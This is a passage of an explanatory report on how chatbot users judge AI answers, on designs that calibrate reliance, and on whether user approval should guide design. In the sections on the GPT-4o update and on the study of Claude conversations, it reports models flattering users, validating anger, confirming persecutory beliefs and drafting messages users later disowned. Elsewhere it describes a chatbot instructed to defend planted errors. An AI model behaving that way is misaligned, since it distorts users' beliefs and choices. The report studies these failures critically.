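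Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision users of these tools. Participants found errors most easily when they already knew something about the subject, so checking was hardest when they most needed the information. Many preferred to ask a person about medical, financial or navigation matters. This precaution is sensible but works only if users can tell in advance which questions are risky. Some interfaces also made checking harder. One participant's screen reader could read an answer aloud, but the participant could not find the text to copy.

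Some blind users already compare the descriptions they get from several apps. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) introduces a tool that automates this comparison. It prompts GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times each to describe an image, then merges the nine descriptions into one that shows the alternatives, such as a table with a "marble or glass" top. It also adds a short summary of where the models agree and disagree.

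Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested the tool on nine images, including a medicine bottle, a map and a photograph of a dragonfly. They saw a single description for three of the images, a plain list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description with its summary for the other three. For each image, they had up to four minutes to point out claims that might be unreliable.

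| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged (total) | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged (total) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants became more suspicious but also more discerning. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 22% of their flags were false alarms with a single description, compared with 13% with the merged version. Eleven of the 15 liked the short summary best, partly because a screen reader takes a long time to read nine descriptions aloud.

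The test favoured the tool in some respects. Chen and colleagues chose difficult or ambiguous images and told participants to look for unreliable claims, which people may not do in daily life. Participants also relied almost entirely on disagreement between the models, which prompted 112 of their 118 flags with the merged version, so they would probably miss a mistake that all the models made. One participant made the opposite error, doubting a correct claim about Romania because only some of the models had mentioned it.

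### Unequal use and skill

People also differ in what they use chatbots for and how well prepared they are to judge the answers. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Among those who used a language model at least weekly, people with a degree had 86% higher odds of using it for practical tasks, such as work or looking up facts, and 45% higher odds of using it for planning. Education made no measurable difference to whether they used it for emotional support or deep conversation.

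Older people used language models less but were more likely to trust their information on elections, law and health. Among weekly users, each extra decade of age was associated with 16% to 26% lower odds of each type of use. In the whole sample, after adjusting for regular use, each extra decade was associated with 12% to 14% higher odds of trusting a model's information on those three subjects.

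An Italian study suggests that some older users are also less able to notice mistakes. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 adults, about 80% of whom used chatbots. Users aged 65 and over rated their ability to recognise errors at −0.10 on a scale from −2 to +2, while those aged 18 to 34 rated theirs at 0.54. Yet the older users asked chatbots for factual information more often than the young adults, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups.

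Among the Italian users, 51.2% had received no training in AI. Those with training used chatbots more often for learning, creating content and finding ideas, but not more often for looking up facts or for leisure. Graduates were more likely than non-graduates to use English with chatbots (56.5% compared with 38.2%), and some users thought English gave more reliable results. Users who speak only Italian cannot switch languages to get a better answer.

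Women were less likely than men to use chatbots. The gap was 5.0 percentage points among people aged 18 to 34 and 17.3 points among those aged 65 and over, after adjusting for education, income and experience with similar technology. This could mean that women miss out on useful help, but 59.5% of the 373 non-users chose not to use chatbots or saw no need to. The other 40.5% didn't know about them or didn't know how to use them.

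The surveys show associations, and they rely on people's own reports of their skills. Savoldi and colleagues point out that women tend to rate their digital skills lower than men do, even when they perform equally well. Both samples leaned towards confident internet users. In the Italian sample, 69% were graduates, compared with about 15% of the population, so the differences across the country may be larger than the survey suggests.

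### How the disadvantages multiply

The factors in the formula multiply, so two moderate disadvantages can produce a large one. Suppose two groups trust a chatbot equally and accept any answer in which they see no mistake. The first group gets 5 wrong answers in 100, catches 40% of them and acts on the other 3. The second gets 15 wrong answers in 100, catches 20% of them and acts on the other 12. The second group gets three times as many wrong answers as the first but acts on four times as many.

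Now suppose the company can make one of two changes. It can add links to sources, which help the first group catch 80% of errors but don't help the second group, whose members can't read the language the sources are in. Or it can improve the model so that the second group gets 10 wrong answers instead of 15.

| Wrong answers acted on, per 100 | First group | Second group | Average if the groups are equal in size | Average if the second group is 10% of users |
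|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| Add links | 1 | 12 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Improve answers for the second group | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

When the groups are equal in size, helping the second group also raises the average more. But when the second group makes up only a tenth of users, a company that looks at the average will add the links, even though they don't help that group at all. Cognitive forcing could have a similar effect if it mostly helps people who already enjoy thinking hard. Advocates of starting with the worst-served users therefore want companies to report results for each group and give extra weight to those who do worst.

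It is less clear how often these disadvantages affect the same people. The evidence on worse answers comes mainly from invented users and converted text, the evidence on checking from blind people, and the evidence on skill from national surveys. The older Italians come closest to a real case of overlap, because they felt less able to recognise errors and looked up more facts, but the survey didn't measure whether they received more wrong answers. Lower use can also offset the other factors, because people who seldom use a chatbot will act on few of its mistakes, although they will also miss most of its benefits.

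### Gains in access

The groups that chatbots serve worst may still gain a great deal from them. A blind person at home alone may have to choose between an imperfect description and none. Participants in Dey and colleagues' study valued being able to read a label or check a private document without asking a relative. They could then save requests to family and friends for matters that needed a person.

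Better models have also made these tools more satisfying. Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*, asked 20 blind and low-vision people to use an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. In a first analysis of 60 uses by six of them, average satisfaction was 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.76 in the researchers' earlier study of older apps. The new sample is small, but the difference is large enough to be evidence of a real improvement.

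These gains are a good reason not to withhold a product until it works equally well for everyone. A delay could hurt the people it was supposed to protect, since they often have the fewest alternatives. The gains are a weaker reason to leave known faults in place. Blind users can benefit from an app and still need a practical way to check its output, and Amazon could train Rufus to handle sentences that omit "is" without making it worse for other shoppers. The choice is harder when money spent on a small group could have prevented more errors among everyone else, because it then depends on how much extra weight the worst-served users should get.

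Greater access also changes what people are willing to ask. Participants in the diary study rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.75 out of 5 on average, and some used it to identify medication and get advice about doses. Many of the people Dey and colleagues interviewed said they would rather ask a person about such things, but a person isn't always available.

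## Do these designs improve users' judgement or only lower their trust?

Lower trust helps users only if they mostly withdraw it from wrong answers. A blind person with nobody else to ask about a medicine label, for example, is no better off if a design makes them doubt a correct reading. Advocates of telling users more expect them to trust more selectively because they can see which answers are weak, while advocates of friction expect the same result because users think before they accept an answer. Evidence that people follow fewer wrong answers only weakly supports either view unless they also keep following the right ones.

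### Three designs on the same questions

Bo and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons. They gave 400 online workers in the United States four problems each. Two were difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with five options each. For the other two, participants estimated the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had prepared beforehand, and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy at each stage. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time, and the advice on the jars ranged from far too low to far too high.

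A control group saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer, which reminded them to verify it because the model might lack information about their situation. For a third group, the researchers highlighted uncertain words, using red for tokens the model had given a probability below about 37% and pink for other tokens below about 61%. A fourth group saw advice that only implied the answer. On the logic questions, the model argued for an option without stating it, and for the jars, the researchers removed the last step of the calculation.

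On the logic questions, participants answered 36.0% correctly on their own and 46.1% after seeing the model's advice. They would have scored about 50% by always accepting the advice, slightly better than they did by choosing when to follow it. If they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the model had it, they would have scored 62.1%.

The table shows how often participants followed helpful advice (RLR) and rejected unhelpful advice (RSR), and the ratio between following helpful and unhelpful advice (ARR).

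| Logic questions | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RSR | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| ARR | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Highlighting and the implicit answer made people reject significantly more wrong advice. People also seemed to follow less of the right advice, though that drop could be due to chance. This pattern looks more like lower trust than better judgement. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ARR, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

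The disclaimer result is encouraging but uncertain. It is based on two questions per person, and its p-value was 0.04. The researchers compared three designs on two tasks. Even if none of the designs had any effect, six independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 about a quarter of the time.

None of the designs improved the ARR on the jars. When the researchers counted almost any movement towards the advice as reliance, the implicit answer raised the share of bad advice that people rejected from 15% to 43%, but cut the share of good advice they followed from 91% to 67%. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, participants in that group also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group. The disclaimer took hardly any extra time, so the designs that people spent longest on were not the ones that helped them most.

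### Why one disclaimer helped and another did nothing

Kıyak and colleagues found that their general warning made no measurable difference, but the medical students in that trial seldom changed their diagnosis anyway. In the logic experiment, the control group followed 56% of the wrong advice, so there was much more over-reliance for a disclaimer to reduce.

The kind of question may matter too. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so people could respond to the disclaimer only by thinking again. That can be enough for a logic question, because the text contains everything needed to find the error. Thinking again helps little with estimating the number of beans in a jar when many are out of sight, or with spotting a false claim about a refund policy. The researchers also acknowledge that the disclaimer might lose its effect as people get used to it. Their experiment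 lasted about ten minutes, which was too short to show this.

### Following too often and following at the wrong times

A user can lose accuracy by following the model too often or too seldom, or by following it on the wrong occasions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these errors by comparing a real person's score with the scores of two hypothetical users. The ideal user makes the best possible choice in every disagreement with the AI. The matched user follows the AI as often as the real person does, but picks the best occasions.

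reliance loss = (ideal score − matched score) / possible gain

discrimination loss = (matched score − actual score) / possible gain

The possible gain is the ideal score minus the score from always following the AI or always ignoring it, whichever is better.

The earlier example of an invented warning shows the difference between improving users' judgement and only lowering their trust. Users followed 70 of 100 right answers and 50 of 100 wrong ones before the warning, and 56 and 40 after it. The calculation below assumes that an ideal user could spot every error, which no real person could.

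| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers followed, of 200 | 120 | 96 |
| Users' correct answers | 120 | 116 |
| Matched user's correct answers | 180 | 196 |
| Reliance loss | 20% | 4% |
| Discrimination loss | 60% | 80% |

The warning led users to follow the chatbot about as often as they should have, but they still followed it in many cases when it was wrong, and they got fewer questions right.

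Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a pre-ChatGPT experiment in which people answered LSAT questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because people over-relied on the system. Participants did follow it more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so a design that only lowered trust would have recovered almost none of it.

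### How the model's accuracy changes the result

A design that lowers trust can still raise accuracy if the model is wrong often enough. Suppose that whenever a user and a model disagree, exactly one of them is right, and call the share of disagreements in which the model is right *p*. Then:

accuracy in disagreements = p × RLR + (1 − p) × RSR

In the invented example, the warning lowers the RLR from 0.70 to 0.56 and raises the RSR from 0.50 to 0.60. If the model improves and those rates stay the same, the effect of the warning reverses.

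| Model right in | Accuracy before the warning | Accuracy after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of disagreements | 54% | 59% |
| 50% of disagreements | 60% | 58% |
| 95% of disagreements | 69% | 56% |

With the most accurate model, the warning would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer from the model did about 27 times as much harm to users as keeping their own wrong answer, which is true of few questions people ask a chatbot.

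The same formula gives a rough limit for the designs in the logic experiment. At the rates in the table, highlighting would help only if the model were right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements, and the implicit answer only if it were right in fewer than about 70%. The disclaimer would help however accurate the model was, because it raised both rates. These limits overstate how much the designs help, since people who rejected wrong advice on the logic questions often had a wrong answer of their own.

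The user's own accuracy also affects how often the model is right when the two disagree. Suppose a model is right on 95% of two-option questions and makes its mistakes independently of the user's. The model is right in about 93% of its disagreements with a novice who is right 60% of the time, but in only about 16% of its disagreements with an expert who is right 99% of the time. A warning that made both users rely more on their own answers could therefore help the expert and harm the novice.

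Real users would not keep the same rates as the model changed. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people quickly came to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-relied on less accurate systems. But the calculation still matters for today's more accurate models, because the more often a model is right, the more good answers a general loss of trust leads users to reject for each mistake it prevents. If a model is right in 95% of disagreements, a user who catches half of its mistakes does better than someone who accepts everything only if they reject fewer than about 1 in 38 of its right answers. Designers of such products therefore need to help people identify the few bad answers rather than make them suspicious of every answer.

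### False confidence

People who feel sure of a wrong answer have little reason to check it. Bo and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence on a five-point scale before and after seeing the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people had wrongly followed or rejected the model's advice than when they had made the right choice. Among the individual groups, this difference was significant only for highlighting, a design meant to convey uncertainty. The disclaimer again did better, as people in that group who followed the model gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

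In a larger study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit that they don't know an answer. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of the questions wrong.

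| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer (first experiment) | 36% | 6% |
| Correct answers, without incentives | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Average confidence, without incentives (0 to 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| Average confidence, with incentives (0 to 100) | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Participants with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right. In another experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, as it does in many search engines, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

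Incentives improved people's behaviour more than they changed their confidence. In the experiment that measured confidence, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among those with access to AI, correct answers rose from 10% to 17% and requests for advice fell, but average confidence hardly changed. People can therefore become more selective about advice without feeling less sure of themselves, which is a reason not to judge a design by confidence ratings.

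Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a model that is usually right. They did put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These models often answered correctly, but all three failed the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives. High confidence would be much less misplaced with these models, except on that question, where the wrong answer might look no different from a correct one.

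*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people in which a recommendation that contradicted their own judgement was linked to lower confidence, especially among those who rejected it. AI advice may have raised confidence on the film questions because many people had no answer of their own for it to contradict. If so, people would gain unearned confidence on subjects they know nothing about and lose confidence when they overrule the AI, even if they are right to do so. A design that only made users less confident would reduce the first problem but make the second worse.

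### Behaviour that marks over-reliance

People's final answers do not show how they came to accept a chatbot's mistake. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 participants worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors and defend them if challenged. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task.

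A browser extension logged participants' clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Software grouped similar stretches of activity, each lasting 10 to 60 seconds. The researchers then compared these groups with how much the chatbot's errors had affected participants' final work, and found five patterns.

| Task | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
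| Article and trip | Did not show the pattern in the next column | Read the task closely before starting |
| Ranking | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves |
| Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Corrected particular words and phrases |
| Ranking | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its reply | Did not show this pattern |

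The last pattern is the most relevant to the case for friction. The nine participants in this group had stopped to think, and some had noticed a problem. One asked the chatbot, "But there is no air on the moon?" But they took their doubts back to the chatbot that had made the mistake, and one participant reported that "it convinced me". A forced pause would not have helped them much, because they needed another source to check.

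The other patterns are harder to interpret. Anyone who pastes a paragraph without editing it will keep its errors, so pasting is linked to over-reliance partly because of how over-reliance is measured. Liu and colleagues also recognise that the time limit or low motivation could produce the same behaviour. With an accurate chatbot, frequent pasting might be an efficient way to plan a trip. The patterns show which users are exposed to the chatbot's errors, but they don't measure users' ability to spot them.

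The researchers suggest using such behaviour to decide when to intervene. If someone pastes repeatedly, for example, the software could mark the names and numbers in the text and offer evidence for them. This would combine friction with information and avoid interrupting users who are already careful. The researchers have not tested the idea, and say they have too little data to build a system that predicts over-reliance.

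### Unrealistic experiments

Most of the evidence comes from situations unlike those in which people use chatbots. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 studies and concluded that researchers largely neglect to reproduce realistic decisions. They also found that getting users to engage with advice is valuable but has drawbacks.

To see enough mistakes, experimenters make the AI wrong far more often than a current product would be on ordinary questions. Half of the advice was wrong in the logic experiment and in the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, and nearly all of it was wrong in the film study. This biases the results in favour of designs that merely lower trust, which look best when the advice is often wrong, as the calculation above shows.

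The two-stage procedure may have the opposite effect, because it adds some friction even for the control group. Ordinary users often ask the chatbot before thinking about the question, so they could gain more from a good design.

Tallies of past results do not settle whether these designs improve judgement or only lower trust. In their smaller review, Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies with a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five with a negative one and six with no explicit effect. These counts are not a success rate for designs meant to help users, because the negative influences include difficult tasks and poor first impressions of the AI. Cognitive forcing and second opinions appear among the positive influences, and displays of the AI's uncertainty among those with no effect. This slightly favours designs that add friction, but in the meal experiment cognitive forcing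 reduced over-reliance while barely changing overall accuracy.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that evaluations of AI tools for clinicians can mislead when they define success as appropriate trust and reliance. A doctor who sees a high risk score may order another test, which neither accepts nor rejects the score. It would be more useful to measure whether the patient was better off than whether the doctor followed the advice.

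### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test the two views together by randomly assigning people to one of four versions of a chatbot: a plain one, one that describes the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, one that requires users to give their own answer first, and one that does both. If advocates of transparency are right, the description alone should help people reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Advocates of friction would expect the description to do little unless users also have to think first. A design that made people follow right and wrong answers less often, by the same proportion, would only have lowered their trust.

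The researchers could not calculate the RLR and RSR for everyone, because both require a first answer from each participant and asking for one is among the designs under test. They could instead add a fifth group without AI and compare the groups' final accuracy, separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. Participants should bring questions whose answers matter to them, be free to check other sources, and use the chatbot for several weeks so that the novelty can wear off. The experiment should use errors the model actually makes, and repeating it with a less accurate model would show whether the best design depends on the model's accuracy.

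Such an experiment would have to be large. Researchers would need nearly 400 wrong answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong answers that people reject. If the model is right 95% of the time, they would need nearly 8,000 answers for each version. In practice they would need even more, because one person's decisions resemble one another. This is why researchers plant errors. A company with millions of users could collect enough conversations quickly, but someone would still have to establish which answers were wrong.

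## Can users' approval guide the design?

Companies can find out which answers users liked far more easily than which answers were wrong. Chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Companies also run A/B tests, where they give some users a new version and compare their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Product teams usually keep what people rate highly and return to.

The argument for letting users' approval guide the design is that users know things the company doesn't. A user who asks how to reply to his angry sister knows her, their history and what he hopes the reply will achieve. A designer who decides that the user should want a different kind of help is being paternalistic and may also be wrong.

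Users also notice faults that tests miss. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reported mostly negative feedback on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what users wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to prioritize making later models "nice to work with". The feedback was collected by a blogger and is not a representative survey, but a company that ignored such complaints would probably make a worse product.

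Overriding users' preferences can also hurt them. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some people grieved when a company changed their AI companion's personality. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review from 2026, includes interviews with 25 users of the companion app Replika, some of whom lost trust in it after updates and grieved for the relationship. Their distress is a good reason to avoid sudden changes, but it is weaker evidence that the companion had been good for them, since people also grieve for bad relationships.

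The main objection to using approval as a guide is that people like to hear they are right, and in experiments they preferred sycophantic models. OpenAI saw this preference affect one of its products in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, went wrong. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

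During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. The weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even when the primary signal still favours honesty. Suppose the company at first scores replies by the primary signal alone, then gives user ratings 40% of the weight.

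| | Primary signal | User ratings | Original score | Score with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With these numbers, training favours the flattering reply over the honest one only when user ratings have more than a third of the weight, so using ratings in training does not always make a model sycophantic.

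OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. Its offline tests, which used prepared questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. The small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

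The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had helped cause the problem, but it also helped reveal it. The episode is stronger evidence against relying on average ratings from a small test than against listening to users at all.

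It is also unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The update changed the model's memory and training data as well, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, blamed unintended effects of the system message used at launch.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain known limitations when it announced updates. Most importantly, it said it would block a launch over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. This lets a few experts overrule many satisfied users. The experts could be wrong, but delaying an update usually does less damage than giving a harmful one to hundreds of millions of people.

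### Approval of potentially disempowering conversations

The GPT-4o episode involved one faulty update. To find out whether approval can mislead in everyday use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of which used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the work took place at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product.

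The study considers people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Anthropic gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude could give them a false idea of how well suited they are to other work or lead them to put status above the creative work they care about. They could also send a cover letter, written by Claude, that hides their real motives.

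A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values or does afterwards. The researchers therefore measured disempowerment potential, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What Claude could distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
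|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Personal subjects carried the most risk. The researchers found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or society, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Because software was the most common subject, an average over all conversations would understate the risk in personal ones.

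Users usually asked for the help that put them at risk. Some wanted Claude to confirm that people were persecuting them, and it replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked what to write to a romantic interest and got complete messages, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users seldom objected to these replies. It is therefore difficult for designers to respect these users' wishes and also protect them.

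To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined over 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The pattern reversed in some cases where users appeared to have been harmed. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and then told it "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

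This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers often identified such harm by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The result for false beliefs is more informative. Some users ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of their false beliefs, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Someone who still believes a falsehood has no reason to withdraw their approval, so waiting longer for a rating would not necessarily reveal the harm.

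Ratings may also influence a chatbot indirectly, through a reward model trained on people's preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select the best replies. Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but a developer who wants to reduce that share would have to reward something else as well.

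### The limits of judging harm from transcripts

A transcript rarely contains enough information to tell good advice from bad. Suppose a woman describes her partner's behaviour, and Claude calls it abusive and tells her to leave. The same exchange may protect her if her account is accurate, or end a good relationship if she has left out her own part in the conflict. A high approval rate could therefore mean that some conversations helped people in ways the researchers could not see.

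Asking for direction is not harmful in itself either. People defer to doctors, and someone who dislikes writing may be happy to send a message a chatbot drafted. The study includes this caveat, but its ratings depend partly on how much users hand over to Claude, so they could flag satisfied users who made a reasonable choice to delegate.

The ratings were also imprecise. More than 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so two sets of random ratings spread evenly across them would be that close about 63% of the time. The distinction between moderate and severe cases is therefore less certain than it appears from the exact figures.

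The study has other limits that could hide harm. Signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and people who regret a decision may never return to mention it. The users who rated conversations may also differ from those who didn't. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the people who gave feedback had changed.

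Even with these limits, the study undermines the assumption that users' approval of a conversation reliably reflects whether it benefits them. It does not show how often the two conflict, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable conversation or how they would have fared after it.

### What companies test before release

Companies now run some tests that don't depend on users' approval. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced one for emotional reliance, which checks whether a model breaks the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. A model that breaks none of them scores 1. OpenAI reported that the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering scored 0.955, up from 0.785 for its predecessor, while the faster version scored 0.938, down from 0.945. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so the scores don't measure how often models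 break these rules in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published in September, describes tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. The model should not engage in romantic roleplay with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage teenagers who need support to contact people they trust. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tests and on the other five kinds of test for young users.

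A product can improve and still not be safe enough. A month later, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after its own testing found failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both OpenAI and the group could be right, because OpenAI had compared its new model with an older one, while the group judged whether the product was acceptable.

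OpenAI has also widened its tests beyond emergencies. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents realistic conversations developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, including some about everyday stress and difficult relationships. The health section of the GPT-6 Astra report includes simulated users who pressure the model over several turns. No heading in the report's chapters on model safety, health and alignment mentions sycophancy, although OpenAI may test for it under another name or without publishing the results.

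In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both is sensible, because a developer could otherwise eliminate flattery by making the model unpleasant. Anthropic's standard safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September also covered user wellbeing.

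All of these tests measure what the model writes, so they can catch a problem like GPT-4o's before release. But to learn whether users become lonelier or make better decisions, researchers have to follow them over time.

### Wellbeing and repeated use

In one of the largest trials of this kind, OpenAI and MIT in 2025 randomly assigned 981 people to use different versions of a chatbot for 28 days. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, the same project surveyed roughly 4,000 ChatGPT users and analysed conversations with its voice version.

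*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, reports that the trial's results suggest more loneliness and emotional reliance among people who used the chatbot heavily or expressed a lot of emotion, but short-term relief or companionship for some others. The researchers assigned each person a version of the chatbot but not an amount of use, so the heaviest users may have been lonelier to begin with. The trial is therefore weak evidence that heavy use makes people lonely.

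Loneliness may explain some of the chatbot use that companies count as success. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier. A broader and more stable measure of social connection instead showed that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

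A company's judgement of a design also depends on which outcome it measures. Petrova (2026) reports a study in which AI companions improved users' mental health but damaged their offline connections. A company would keep such a product if it measured only mood, but might withdraw it if it measured only time with friends. Sharma and colleagues cite two other randomised trials of sustained use, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing.

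People may also return for reasons other than benefit. Some companion apps unlock new features for frequent users or have the companion act as if it needs daily attention, so people may visit because they feel obliged to. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes research in which some people's use had become addictive and affected their daily lives, and suggests that chatbot design could be partly to blame.

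However, researchers have often used the word "addiction" too loosely. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, using strict psychological definitions, and did not find enough evidence to show true attachment or a distinct addiction (as reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*).

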